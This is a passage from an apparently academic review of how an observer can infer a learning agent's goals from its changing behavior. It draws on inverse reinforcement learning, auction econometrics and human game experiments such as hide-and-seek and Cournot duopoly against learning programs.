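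r(s, a) = α ln π₂(a | s) + αγ × (expected gap between π₁ and π₂ in the next situation)

Here γ is the discount factor, and the gap is the average of ln(π₁/π₂) over the actions π₁ would take. Jacq and colleagues proved that this r leads to the same best policy as the true reward. The two rewards may differ by a bonus that the agent receives on entering a situation and gives back on leaving it.

They checked the formula in a small grid world. The learner began by moving at random, which scored −19.7, and one soft improvement raised its score to 0.72. An observer that knew both policies computed the reward, optimized it and scored 5.68, the highest score possible.

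The next test is more relevant to misreading because the observer's assumptions were wrong. It assumed α = 0.7 when the true value was 0.3, and three of the four learners did not use the assumed rule at all. The observer also saw 1,000 moves per update instead of the policies.

| Learner's actual rule | Learner's best score | Observer's score |
|---|---|---|
| Soft policy improvement (as assumed) | 4.18 | 4.68 |
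| Soft value iteration | 3.59 | 4.73 |
| Q-learning | 3.99 | 3.65 |
| Random steps between random play and the best policy | 1.76 | 3.95 |

Jacq and colleagues conclude that the method hardly depends on the learner's algorithm. They base this on the scores of an agent trained on the recovered reward, but an agent can score well with a reward that is wrong in many respects.

The formula gets the sign wrong for the gradient learner B. B's policy ignores the previous round, so the gap term is the same after either move, and the formula puts the net value of cooperating at α ln(y / (1 − y)). With α = 1, this is +2.2 when B cooperates 90 percent of the time and +0.85 at 70 percent, but the true value is −0.2. A would infer that B gains from cooperating, when B loses by it and is cooperating less for that reason. The formula depends on B's current rate of cooperation, which is still high because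 B started high and takes small steps.

Jacq and colleagues also ran experiments with simulated robots that learned to move by PPO. They scaled the scores so that the learner's first observed policy counts as 0 and its last as 1. Observers scored 1.54, 1.40 and 1.53 with three of the robots, but −0.99 with Hopper, a one-legged robot that often falls over early in training. Jacq and colleagues suspect that the observer thought the learner found lying on the ground rewarding, when it was there only because it hadn't yet learned to stay upright.

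### Fitting a reward to gradient steps

Ramponi, Drappo and Restelli (2020), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from a Gradient-based Learner*, start from the direction of change itself. They assume that the learner's reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as "entered the blue area", with unknown weights ω. Let Gₜ be the matrix that shows how the expected total of each feature changes with each policy parameter at step t. A gradient learner with step size αₜ then changes its parameters by

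Δₜ = αₜ Gₜ ω

The observer chooses the weights that make the sum of squared differences between the two sides as small as possible:

ω = (Σ αₜ² GₜᵀGₜ)⁻¹ (Σ αₜ GₜᵀΔₜ)

This is ordinary least squares, and it requires the first bracket to be invertible. The invented example shows what that condition means. Let the two features be B's payoff and A's payoff, with weights ω₁ and ω₂ and a step size of 0.1. During the slide, y fell by 0.02 per step:

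−0.02 = 0.1 × (−0.2ω₁ + 1.6ω₂)

The weights (1, 0) of a selfish B solve this equation, and so do the weights (0, −1/8) of a weakly hostile one. No amount of further observation at f = 0.6 helps, because every step gives the same equation. When A cuts f to 0.2 and y rises by 0.06 per step, A gets a second equation:

0.06 = 0.1 × (0.6ω₁ + 1.2ω₂)

Only (1, 0) solves both equations. If y had fallen by 0.015 instead, the only solution would have been (0, −1/8). A's test therefore makes the bracket invertible. A doesn't need to know the right step size, as long as it stays constant, because an error in A's value for it multiplies both weights by the same factor.

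In practice an observer sees a learner's moves, not its parameters, so Ramponi and colleagues' full algorithm, LOGEL, first finds the policy that makes each batch of moves most probable. It then alternates between estimating the step sizes and the weights until both stop changing. LOGEL allows a different step size at every update, which is realistic but loses information when the policy is a single number like B's, because only the signs of the two changes then constrain c. Every c between −0.5 and 0.125 fits those signs.

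Ramponi and colleagues proved that the error in the weights shrinks as the observer sees more play from each policy. Watching more updates also helps, but part of the error bound doesn't shrink with the number of updates, because noisy estimates of G bias the result. This bias did not seem to matter in their grid world. With accurate estimates of G, a single update was enough to recover the weights.

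They then compared LOGEL with the method of Jacq and colleagues on four kinds of learner. LOGEL recovered the weights of all four, including a Q-learner and two soft learners that don't take gradient steps. The older method failed on the policy-gradient learner and needed more updates than LOGEL for two of the others. Comparing recovered weights with true ones tests whether a method has inferred the right aims much more directly than comparing scores does, and this stricter test shows that the older method depends on the learning rule after all.

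LOGEL also found a useful reward for Hopper, where the older method failed again. This comparison was less even, since LOGEL had to learn weights for only two features, the distance covered and the effort spent, while the older method had to learn a neural network.

Too short a list of features can also mislead the observer. Suppose A's list contains only B's payoff, and B is the weakly hostile learner. The best-fitting weight is then −0.125, and A would conclude that B was trying to lower its own payoff. Least squares returns this weight even though it fits poorly, predicting a rise at f = 0.6 where B's cooperation fell. An observer has to check the remaining error to notice that the true motive is missing from its list.

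In both studies, each learner learned in an environment where nothing else was learning. With two learners, A would have to recompute G whenever its own policy changed. If B were shaping A, B's steps would not follow the gradient of B's own payoff.

### How much the assumed rule can be relaxed

Later work differs mainly in how much it assumes about the learner. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Non-Stationary Learning Agents* (2024) uses only recorded states and actions, but assumes a particular policy-gradient algorithm and a small, known step size. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) does not assume that the behavior comes from any particular learning or control algorithm.

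*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) analyzes how much an observer can learn about a single learner's reward under two assumptions. If the observer knows only that the learner is no-regret, it can identify the learner's preferred action and nothing more. The observer predicts that the learner's last action is its favorite, and over the whole record the loss from this guess is at most one point more than the learner's regret.

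A simple example proves that the observer can't do better. A learner that always plays the first action has no regret if that action is worth 1 and the rest are worth 0, or if all actions are worth the same. The observer sees the same record in both cases, so it can't tell a strong preference from indifference. Similarly, selfish and hostile no-regret learners both end up defecting in the prisoner's dilemma, so the observer can't tell them apart by their favorite action.

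The second assumption is that the learner chooses each action with probability proportional to exp(β × its current estimate of that action's reward), and that its estimates converge to the true rewards. Such a learner still takes worse actions sometimes, and takes the worst ones least often. An observer can therefore infer the reward of every action, up to an additive constant, from how often the learner takes each one in the long run. For example, if β is 1 and the learner takes one action three times as often as another, the first action's reward is higher by ln 3, or about 1.1.

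In this case, the learner's average behavior is informative, but only because the early, mistaken behavior becomes a negligible part of a long record. The observer also has to know β, and the error bound is large when the learner rarely takes some action. Abdel Sadek and colleagues leave open what an observer could gain by acting, as A does when it reduces its forgiveness, instead of only watching.

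### Values inferred from auction records

Economists face a similar problem with real learners. Search engines auction the ad positions beside their results. Each advertiser bids an amount per click, and the engine ranks the advertisers by their bids, adjusted by a score. In the common "generalized second-price" format, an advertiser pays the lowest bid that would have kept its position for each click it receives. The engine can observe the bids but not v, the value of a click to the advertiser.

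The traditional approach assumes an equilibrium, in which every bid is the best reply to the others, and works backwards from bids to values. Nekipelov, Syrgkanis and Tardos (2015), in *Econometrics for Learning Agents*, assume only that bidders learn well enough to have low regret. For any alternative bid b, let ΔP(b) be the extra clicks that the advertiser would have received by always bidding b, and ΔC(b) the extra cost. An advertiser with value v has a regret of at most ε if

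v × ΔP(b) ≤ ΔC(b) + ε, for every b

Each alternative bid puts a limit on v, the advertiser's value per click. Suppose a higher bid would have brought 10 more clicks a day for 30 dollars more, and a lower bid would have lost 10 clicks and saved 15 dollars. An advertiser without regret must then value a click at between 1.50 and 3 dollars. If we allow a regret of 5 dollars a day, the range widens to between 1 and 3.50 dollars. To get a single estimate, Nekipelov and colleagues pick the value for which the regret is smallest relative to what the best fixed bid would have earned.

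Nekipelov and colleagues applied this method to a week of records from Bing, Microsoft's search engine. They chose nine accounts that probably used bidding programs, since their bids changed often, up to several times an hour. On average, advertisers bid about 60 percent of their inferred value. In each account, the bids on almost 30 percent of the listings (advertisements with their own bids) fitted some value with practically no regret. The relative regret of the other listings was spread fairly evenly between 0 and 40 percent, which they interpret as a sign that the advertisers were still learning how to bid on them.

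High regret can have other causes. The calculation assumes that an advertiser's value stays the same all week. For a few listings, the estimates implied bids above value, and Nekipelov and colleagues suggest that a market shock may have changed the true value. The method can't separate this change of aims from learning, because regret is a sum over rounds and shuffling the rounds would leave every estimate the same. The method allows for learning but doesn't use the direction in which the bids moved.

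### Checking the estimates against known values

The Bing records don't contain the true values, so they can't show which assumption is more accurate. Nisan and Noti (2016), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Regret-Based Econometrics*, used an experiment in which the researchers assigned the values. The 120 participants competed in groups of five, in 1,500 simulated auctions over 25 minutes. Each player received a random value of 21, 27, 33, 39 or 45 coins per click. Half of the groups used the generalized second-price rule, and the other half used the VCG rule, under which bidding one's true value is always best.

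The players never settled into an equilibrium. They changed their bids more and more often as the game went on, even under the VCG rule. Nisan and Noti estimated the players' values from the second half of each game and measured the typical error as a percentage of the true value.

| Auction rule | Assumption | Error |
|---|---|---|
| VCG | low regret | 23.4% |
| VCG | equilibrium (value = average bid) | 23.4% |
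| Second-price | low regret | 25.5% |
| Second-price | best reply to the others' usual bids | 28.9% |
| Second-price | equilibrium with VCG prices | 30.6% |

The method with the weaker assumption did at least as well as those with stronger ones, although only its advantage over the last method was statistically significant. Assuming an equilibrium that did not exist reduced accuracy surprisingly little.

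The errors depended far more on the player's value. Players with the highest value earned within 6 percent of what the best fixed bid would have earned, while those with the lowest value fell short of it by more than half. The low-value players overbid, so every method overestimated their values on average in the second-price auctions. The low-regret method estimated their value at about 29 coins instead of 21, or 137 percent of the true value. Their regret stayed high after the initial learning phase, which weakens the idea that high regret in the Bing records must mean learning.

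Nisan and Noti suggest that players who ought to lose find losing frustrating and keep trying to win. The values were assigned at random, so the players' characters can't explain the difference. An observer who knew only the bids would have overestimated how much these players wanted clicks. Or perhaps the players also wanted to win, a motive that the experimenters had not assigned and the methods did not include. In that case, part of the measured error isn't an error about motives.

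Later work improved the accuracy of these methods and identified another motive. *A "Quantal Regret" Method for Structural Econometrics in Repeated Games* (2017) allows for players who reduce their regret imperfectly. In experiments with two-by-two games, its estimates were more accurate than those of the minimum-regret and equilibrium methods. *Advancing Ad Auction Realism* (2023) infers values through the bidders' learning algorithms and works for any auction format. *Bid Prediction in Repeated Auctions with Learning* (2020) estimates each bidder's update rule together with its value. On real search auctions, its models of no-regret learning predicted bids better than models of bidders who always play the best reply. It also found strong evidence that advertisers value having their advertisement seen as well as clicked, a motive the earlier studies had left out.

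These auction studies estimate how much a bidder values what it bids on, which is one part of its aims. They don't test whether it wants to harm a rival, and low regret would be a poor guide to that. In a second-price ad auction, a bidder can raise its bid to just below that of the rival ranked above it. The rival then pays more per click, while the bidder's own position and price stay the same. The bidder's regret doesn't change either, so the estimate of its value would be the same whether it raised the bid out of malice or by accident.

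## Experiments with people

A guessing game shows how people's choices change when they expect others to learn. Each player picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever comes closest to two thirds of the average wins. Suppose the average in the last round was 45. A player who expects the others to repeat their choices picks 30. The others can also see that 30 would have won, so a player who expects them to learn from this predicts an average of 30 and picks 20.

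### Learners and teachers

Camerer, Ho and Chong (2002), in *Sophisticated EWA Learning and Strategic Teaching in Repeated Games*, used this kind of game and a repeated trust game to test a model that mixes two kinds of player. An adaptive player keeps a running score for every action and favors actions with high scores. The score depends on what the action earned when the player chose it and, with less weight, on what it would have earned when the player didn't. A sophisticated player forecasts what the others will do, taking into account what the adaptive players will have learned, and chooses the best reply.

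Some sophisticated players also plan several rounds ahead, and may accept a loss now so that the others learn something that benefits the planner later. Economists call this strategic teaching, which is the same idea as opponent shaping. The mixed model predicted people's choices better than a model with only adaptive players.

Teaching is easiest to see in a trust game. Suppose a borrower meets eight lenders in turn, and each lender knows what happened before. The borrower gets 3 points for taking a loan and defaulting, 2 for repaying, and 0 if it gets no loan. If it defaults on the first lender and nobody lends again, it earns 3 points. If it repays seven times and then defaults, it earns 17. A borrower that always repays earns 16. For the first seven rounds, nobody can tell the honest borrower from the one that is teaching lenders to trust it. The second borrower's aims are the same throughout,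 though the eighth lender may think the default shows that a good borrower has turned bad.

*Strategic Teaching and Equilibrium Models of Repeated Trust and Entry Games* (2002) deals with this ambiguity by separately estimating how many players are honest or aggressive by disposition. For this estimate, the researchers had people play one-shot games, which have no later round to teach for. They then fitted a teaching model to about 25,000 observations from 28 sessions of eight-round games. In the model, short-run players learn from experience, and long-run players either teach them or always behave honestly or aggressively.

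The teaching model fitted only modestly better than an equilibrium model, in which players make errors but otherwise predict each other correctly. The advantage is too small to show that people think of others as learners, since reasoning about a borrower's reputation leads to similar choices. A later version by Chong, Camerer and Ho, in *A learning-based model of repeated games with incomplete information*, also allows for long-run players who don't look ahead and so don't teach.

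### Allowing for one's own influence

Teaching a co-player requires planning over several rounds, but a person can also account for a co-player's learning one move at a time, by asking what the co-player learned from the last move. In *Neural correlates of mentalizing-related computations during strategic interactions in humans*, Hampton, Bossaerts and O'Doherty (2008) developed a model of this reasoning, called the influence model, and scanned people's brains while they played a two-player strategy game.

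The model is easiest to explain with hide-and-seek. A hider chooses between a wall and a tree, and a seeker wins by looking in the right place. Let p be the seeker's estimate of the probability that the hider will choose the wall. Let P be 1 if the hider chose the wall in the last round and 0 if it chose the tree. A seeker who only tracks frequencies updates the estimate like this:

p (new) = p + η(P − p)

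The factor η sets how much weight the latest move gets. This rule can follow a hider whose habits change, but it leaves out the seeker's own effect on those habits.

Now suppose the hider tracks the seeker in the same way. Let q be the probability that the hider expects the seeker to look behind the wall, and let Q be 1 if the seeker did so in the last round and 0 otherwise. The hider's expectation changes by η(Q − q). When the hider expects the seeker at the wall, it prefers the tree, so p has to fall as q rises. With a standard formula for noisy choices, the seeker's rule becomes

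p (new) = p + η(P − p) − λp(1 − p)(Q − q)

The last term is the influence correction. Its weight, λ, is larger when the hider learns faster or responds more sharply to what it expects. The seeker can't observe q but can work it out from p, because a hider that favors the tree must expect the seeker at the wall.

Suppose p and q are both 0.5, η is 0.2 and λ is 1. The two rules then recommend different next moves.

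| Seeker looked | Hider was | Frequency rule: new p | Next look | Influence rule: new p | Next look |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wall | Wall | 0.60 | Wall | 0.475 | Tree |
| Wall | Tree | 0.40 | Tree | 0.275 | Tree |
| Tree | Wall | 0.60 | Wall | 0.725 | Wall |
| Tree | Tree | 0.40 | Tree | 0.525 | Wall |

A seeker following the frequency rule goes wherever the hider was last time, while one following the influence rule moves away from its own last choice, because the hider has just learned to avoid that place.

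The influence rule is an advantage only if the hider learns. If the hider chooses the wall 65 percent of the time whatever the seeker does, a seeker who alternates, wrongly assuming that the hider reacts, wins half the rounds, while one who always looks behind the wall wins 65 percent.

People's choices fitted the influence model better than the frequency rule. Hampton (2007), in *Model-Based Decision Making in the Human Brain*, describes the game as an inspection game in which players used knowledge of how their actions would influence their opponent. Hampton also found signals in the medial prefrontal cortex and the superior temporal sulcus that such a strategy would need. A later study used a similar game, in which an employee earns credits by working when the employer inspects and by shirking when the employer doesn't. After working, the employee can expect less inspection and may do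 better by shirking next.

Brain scans show which activity accompanies a strategy, but not whether the strategy depends on it. Hill and colleagues (2017) tested this dependence in *A causal account of the brain network computations underlying strategic social behavior* by using magnetic stimulation to disrupt the right temporoparietal junction, a region toward the back of the brain. This reduced the behavioral and neural signs that players were estimating their effect on the opponent's strategy. It also weakened the region's connections with the medial prefrontal cortex.

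The medial prefrontal cortex itself may be less essential. *Preserved higher-order mentalising during strategic interactions after medial prefrontal cortex damage* tested 33 people with damage to this region, 16 with damage elsewhere and 73 healthy people in the inspection game. It reports that the ability to reason about the opponent survived the damage. The study treats alternating between choices as a marker of such reasoning. But people also tend to alternate too much when they are only trying to be unpredictable, so alternation alone is ambiguous evidence that a player is modeling the opponent's learning.

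### The same learners in two settings

Devaine, Hollard and Daunizeau (2014), in *The Social Bayesian Brain*, tested whether people learn differently when they believe another mind is involved. They recruited 29 people and analyzed the results of 26, after excluding three who did very badly on a memory task. Each person played four games of hide-and-seek, supposedly against other players, and four sessions with a pair of slot machines. In both settings, the real opponent was a computer program. Each game had 60 rounds. In each round, participants had 1.3 seconds to choose, and they earned 1 point for a correct choice and 0 for a wrong one.

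One program chose at random, with a 65 percent chance of picking one of the options. The other three learned from the participant's choices. The simplest, called 0-ToM (for "theory of mind"), tracked how often the participant chose each option and allowed for that frequency to change gradually. 1-ToM assumed that the participant was a 0-ToM player and predicted what such a player would have learned. 2-ToM assumed that the participant was either a 0-ToM or a 1-ToM player and estimated which was more likely.

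| Program | Participants in hide-and-seek | Participants at the slot machines |
|---|---|---|
| Biased random | won | won |
| 0-ToM | won | broke even |
| 1-ToM | won | lost |
| 2-ToM | broke even | lost |

Devaine and colleagues scored each game as the number of correct choices minus the number of wrong ones. The average was +1.79 in hide-and-seek and −1.28 at the slot machines. The difference was statistically significant (p = 0.002) but small, about 31 correct choices out of 60 compared with 29.

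At the slot machines, participants tended to choose the option that had just won and to repeat their own last choice. In hide-and-seek, they did both less often and alternated more. Devaine and colleagues fitted 14 models to the choices. Models that represent the opponent's beliefs fit best in hide-and-seek, and models that don't fit best at the slot machines. In hide-and-seek, 2-ToM was most often the best fit, and versions of the influence model fit worse than the ToM models.

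None of the 14 models compared specifically represented a simple habit of alternating. A general regression on both players' past moves could capture such a habit, but it had 17 parameters and the comparison penalized complexity. A person who alternated to be unpredictable might therefore have looked like someone with a model of the hider's beliefs.

The difference in scores could also have other explanations. Participants always played hide-and-seek first, so they may have been more tired when they reached the slot machines. Devaine and colleagues point out that practice should have helped at the slot machines, and that tiredness or boredom should also have lowered scores against the biased random program, which were the same in both settings. However, a test of whether the effect of the setting depended on the opponent found no significant interaction, so the experiment does not firmly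 establish that the setting mattered only against learners.

Afterwards, most participants said they had tried to adapt to their opponent's strategy in hide-and-seek but had looked for patterns over time at the slot machines. Some noticed that the hiders were responding to their choices but thought the slot machines followed complicated, predetermined sequences. They had mistaken a learner for a fixed process, and repeated losses did not correct them. Their scores hardly improved during a session.

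This is evidence that people can miss a co-player's learning altogether if they don't expect it. It isn't evidence that people misjudge a co-player's aims, because the slot machine players did not think the machine had turned against them, and the hide-and-seek players knew from the start that the hider wanted them to lose.

People also differ in how they model a co-player. *A neural signature of adaptive mentalization* found that most participants could adapt when their opponent became more or less sophisticated, although individuals varied considerably. *Computational Phenotyping of Two-Person Interactions Reveals Differential Neural Response to Depth-of-Thought* (Xiang, Ray and colleagues, 2012) classified players in 195 pairs as low, medium or high in depth of thought, based on how rich a model of their partner their choices implied. The game involved exchange and reciprocity, so players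 had to infer their partner's intentions as well as predict their moves. But the researchers inferred depth from the players' choices, and a rich model of a partner may still be wrong.

### People against learning algorithms

In the experiment by Devaine and colleagues, people did not know that they were playing against programs. In the internet experiment in *Rage Against the Machines* (Dürsch, Kolb and colleagues, 2005), people knew they were playing against a computer but not which of five learning rules it used. They played a Cournot duopoly, a game in which two firms each choose how much to produce and the price falls as total output rises.

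The first computer chose the best reply to the participant's previous output. The second used fictitious play, choosing the best reply to the participant's whole record. The third imitated, the fourth repeated choices that had worked well before, and the fifth used trial and error. Participants often tried to teach the computers and could exploit every rule except imitation.

An example with invented numbers shows why imitation is different. Suppose the price is 120 minus total output, and production costs nothing. If both firms produce 40, the price is 40 and each earns 1,600 points. Neither can gain by changing its output alone. If the human then raises output to 60 and keeps it there, the human earns 400 points less in the first round. The computer's rule determines what happens next.

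| Round | Computer's output | Human's profit | Computer's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the change | 40 | 1,600 | 1,600 |
| First round at 60 | 40 | 1,200 | 800 |
| Next, if the computer best-replies | 30 | 1,800 | 900 |
| Next, if it copies the more profitable firm | 60 | 0 | 0 |

The computer that best-replies cuts its output, and from then on the human earns 200 points more per round than before. The imitator copies the human's output because the human earned more in the first round at 60. At any positive price, the larger producer earns more, so the imitator follows increases but not decreases. If the human now cuts output to 30, the human earns 900 and the imitator earns 1,800, so the imitator stays at 60.

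The imitator copies whichever output earned more, without trying to punish anyone, and it got the figure of 60 from the human. But a human who expected it to learn by best replies would probably find its behavior hostile, because it seems to answer an increase with an increase, destroy both firms' profits and then refuse to cooperate. A person who models a co-player as a learner but assumes the wrong learning rule could thus mistake copying for retaliation.

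*Rage Against the Machines* measured how well people did against each rule and whether they tried to influence the computer. Neither measure shows what they thought about the computer. A participant could exploit the best-replying computer without understanding its rule, by trying a high output and noticing that the computer lowered its own. This also required no goodwill, as when LOLA agents exploited naive learners.

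### Better prediction and less blame

Predicting a learner more accurately does not necessarily lead a person to judge it more kindly. In hide-and-seek, a seeker who understands the hider better sees more clearly that the hider is trying to win. In the trust game, a lender who understands strategic teaching has more reason to distrust seven honest repayments. An accurate model of the learner should reduce blame only when the learner is harmless.

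Games with common interests leave players more room to interpret each other's choices charitably. In a stag hunt, for example, a partner who gives up on the stag for the safer hares may have lost confidence rather than goodwill. In *Neural Mechanisms of Belief Inference during Cooperative Games*, Yoshida, Seymour and colleagues had people play this game with a computer that reasoned at different levels of sophistication. The study modeled how people inferred the computer's sophistication, but not whether they blamed it when a joint hunt failed.

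None of these experiments told participants that a partner was still learning and then measured blame, trust or retaliation. *The role of social cognition in decision making*, a review, describes experiments that varied a different belief, whether the partner was a human or a computer. Activity in the medial prefrontal cortex was greater when people believed they were playing a human, even where the partner's play was identical, so beliefs about a partner affect how the brain processes the same moves. But the supposed computer chose at random or followed simple rules, so the comparison does not show how people would judge a program they knew was learning.

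An experiment on blame would have to include both harmless and hostile partners. Otherwise, researchers could mistake general leniency for better judgment. Suppose 200 people hear nothing about learning and another 200 hear that their partner is still learning. In each group, half face a harmless learner and half a hostile partner. These results are invented:

| Group | Judge the harmless learner hostile | Judge the hostile partner hostile | Correct judgments |
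|---|---|---|---|
| Told nothing | 60 of 100 | 80 of 100 | 60% |
| Told the partner is learning | 30 of 100 | 50 of 100 | 60% |

The information halves the number of false accusations, but it also makes people miss more real hostility. People become more charitable but no more accurate. If the experiment had included only harmless partners, the information would have seemed clearly beneficial.

Retaliation would be a poor measure on its own. In the earlier example of A and B, the right response to B's harmless learning was to forgive fewer defections, which an observer could easily mistake for revenge. Experimenters would learn more by asking participants to forecast how B would respond to less forgiveness, since a selfish learner and a hostile one would respond differently. They could pay participants for accurate forecasts to encourage careful answers, and ask separately how much they blame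 B.

Most laboratory games also remove much of the uncertainty that makes betrayal hard to recognize. The experimenters usually announce the payoffs and keep them fixed, so a participant knows what the other player is supposed to want. In Nisan and Noti's auctions, though, people sometimes seemed to pursue other aims, such as winning for its own sake. A real partner's aims can change during a relationship, and the partner can explain a lapse, apologize for it or lie about it. People playing sixty rounds of hide-and-seek, with just over a second for each choice, have no opportunity to weigh such explanations.
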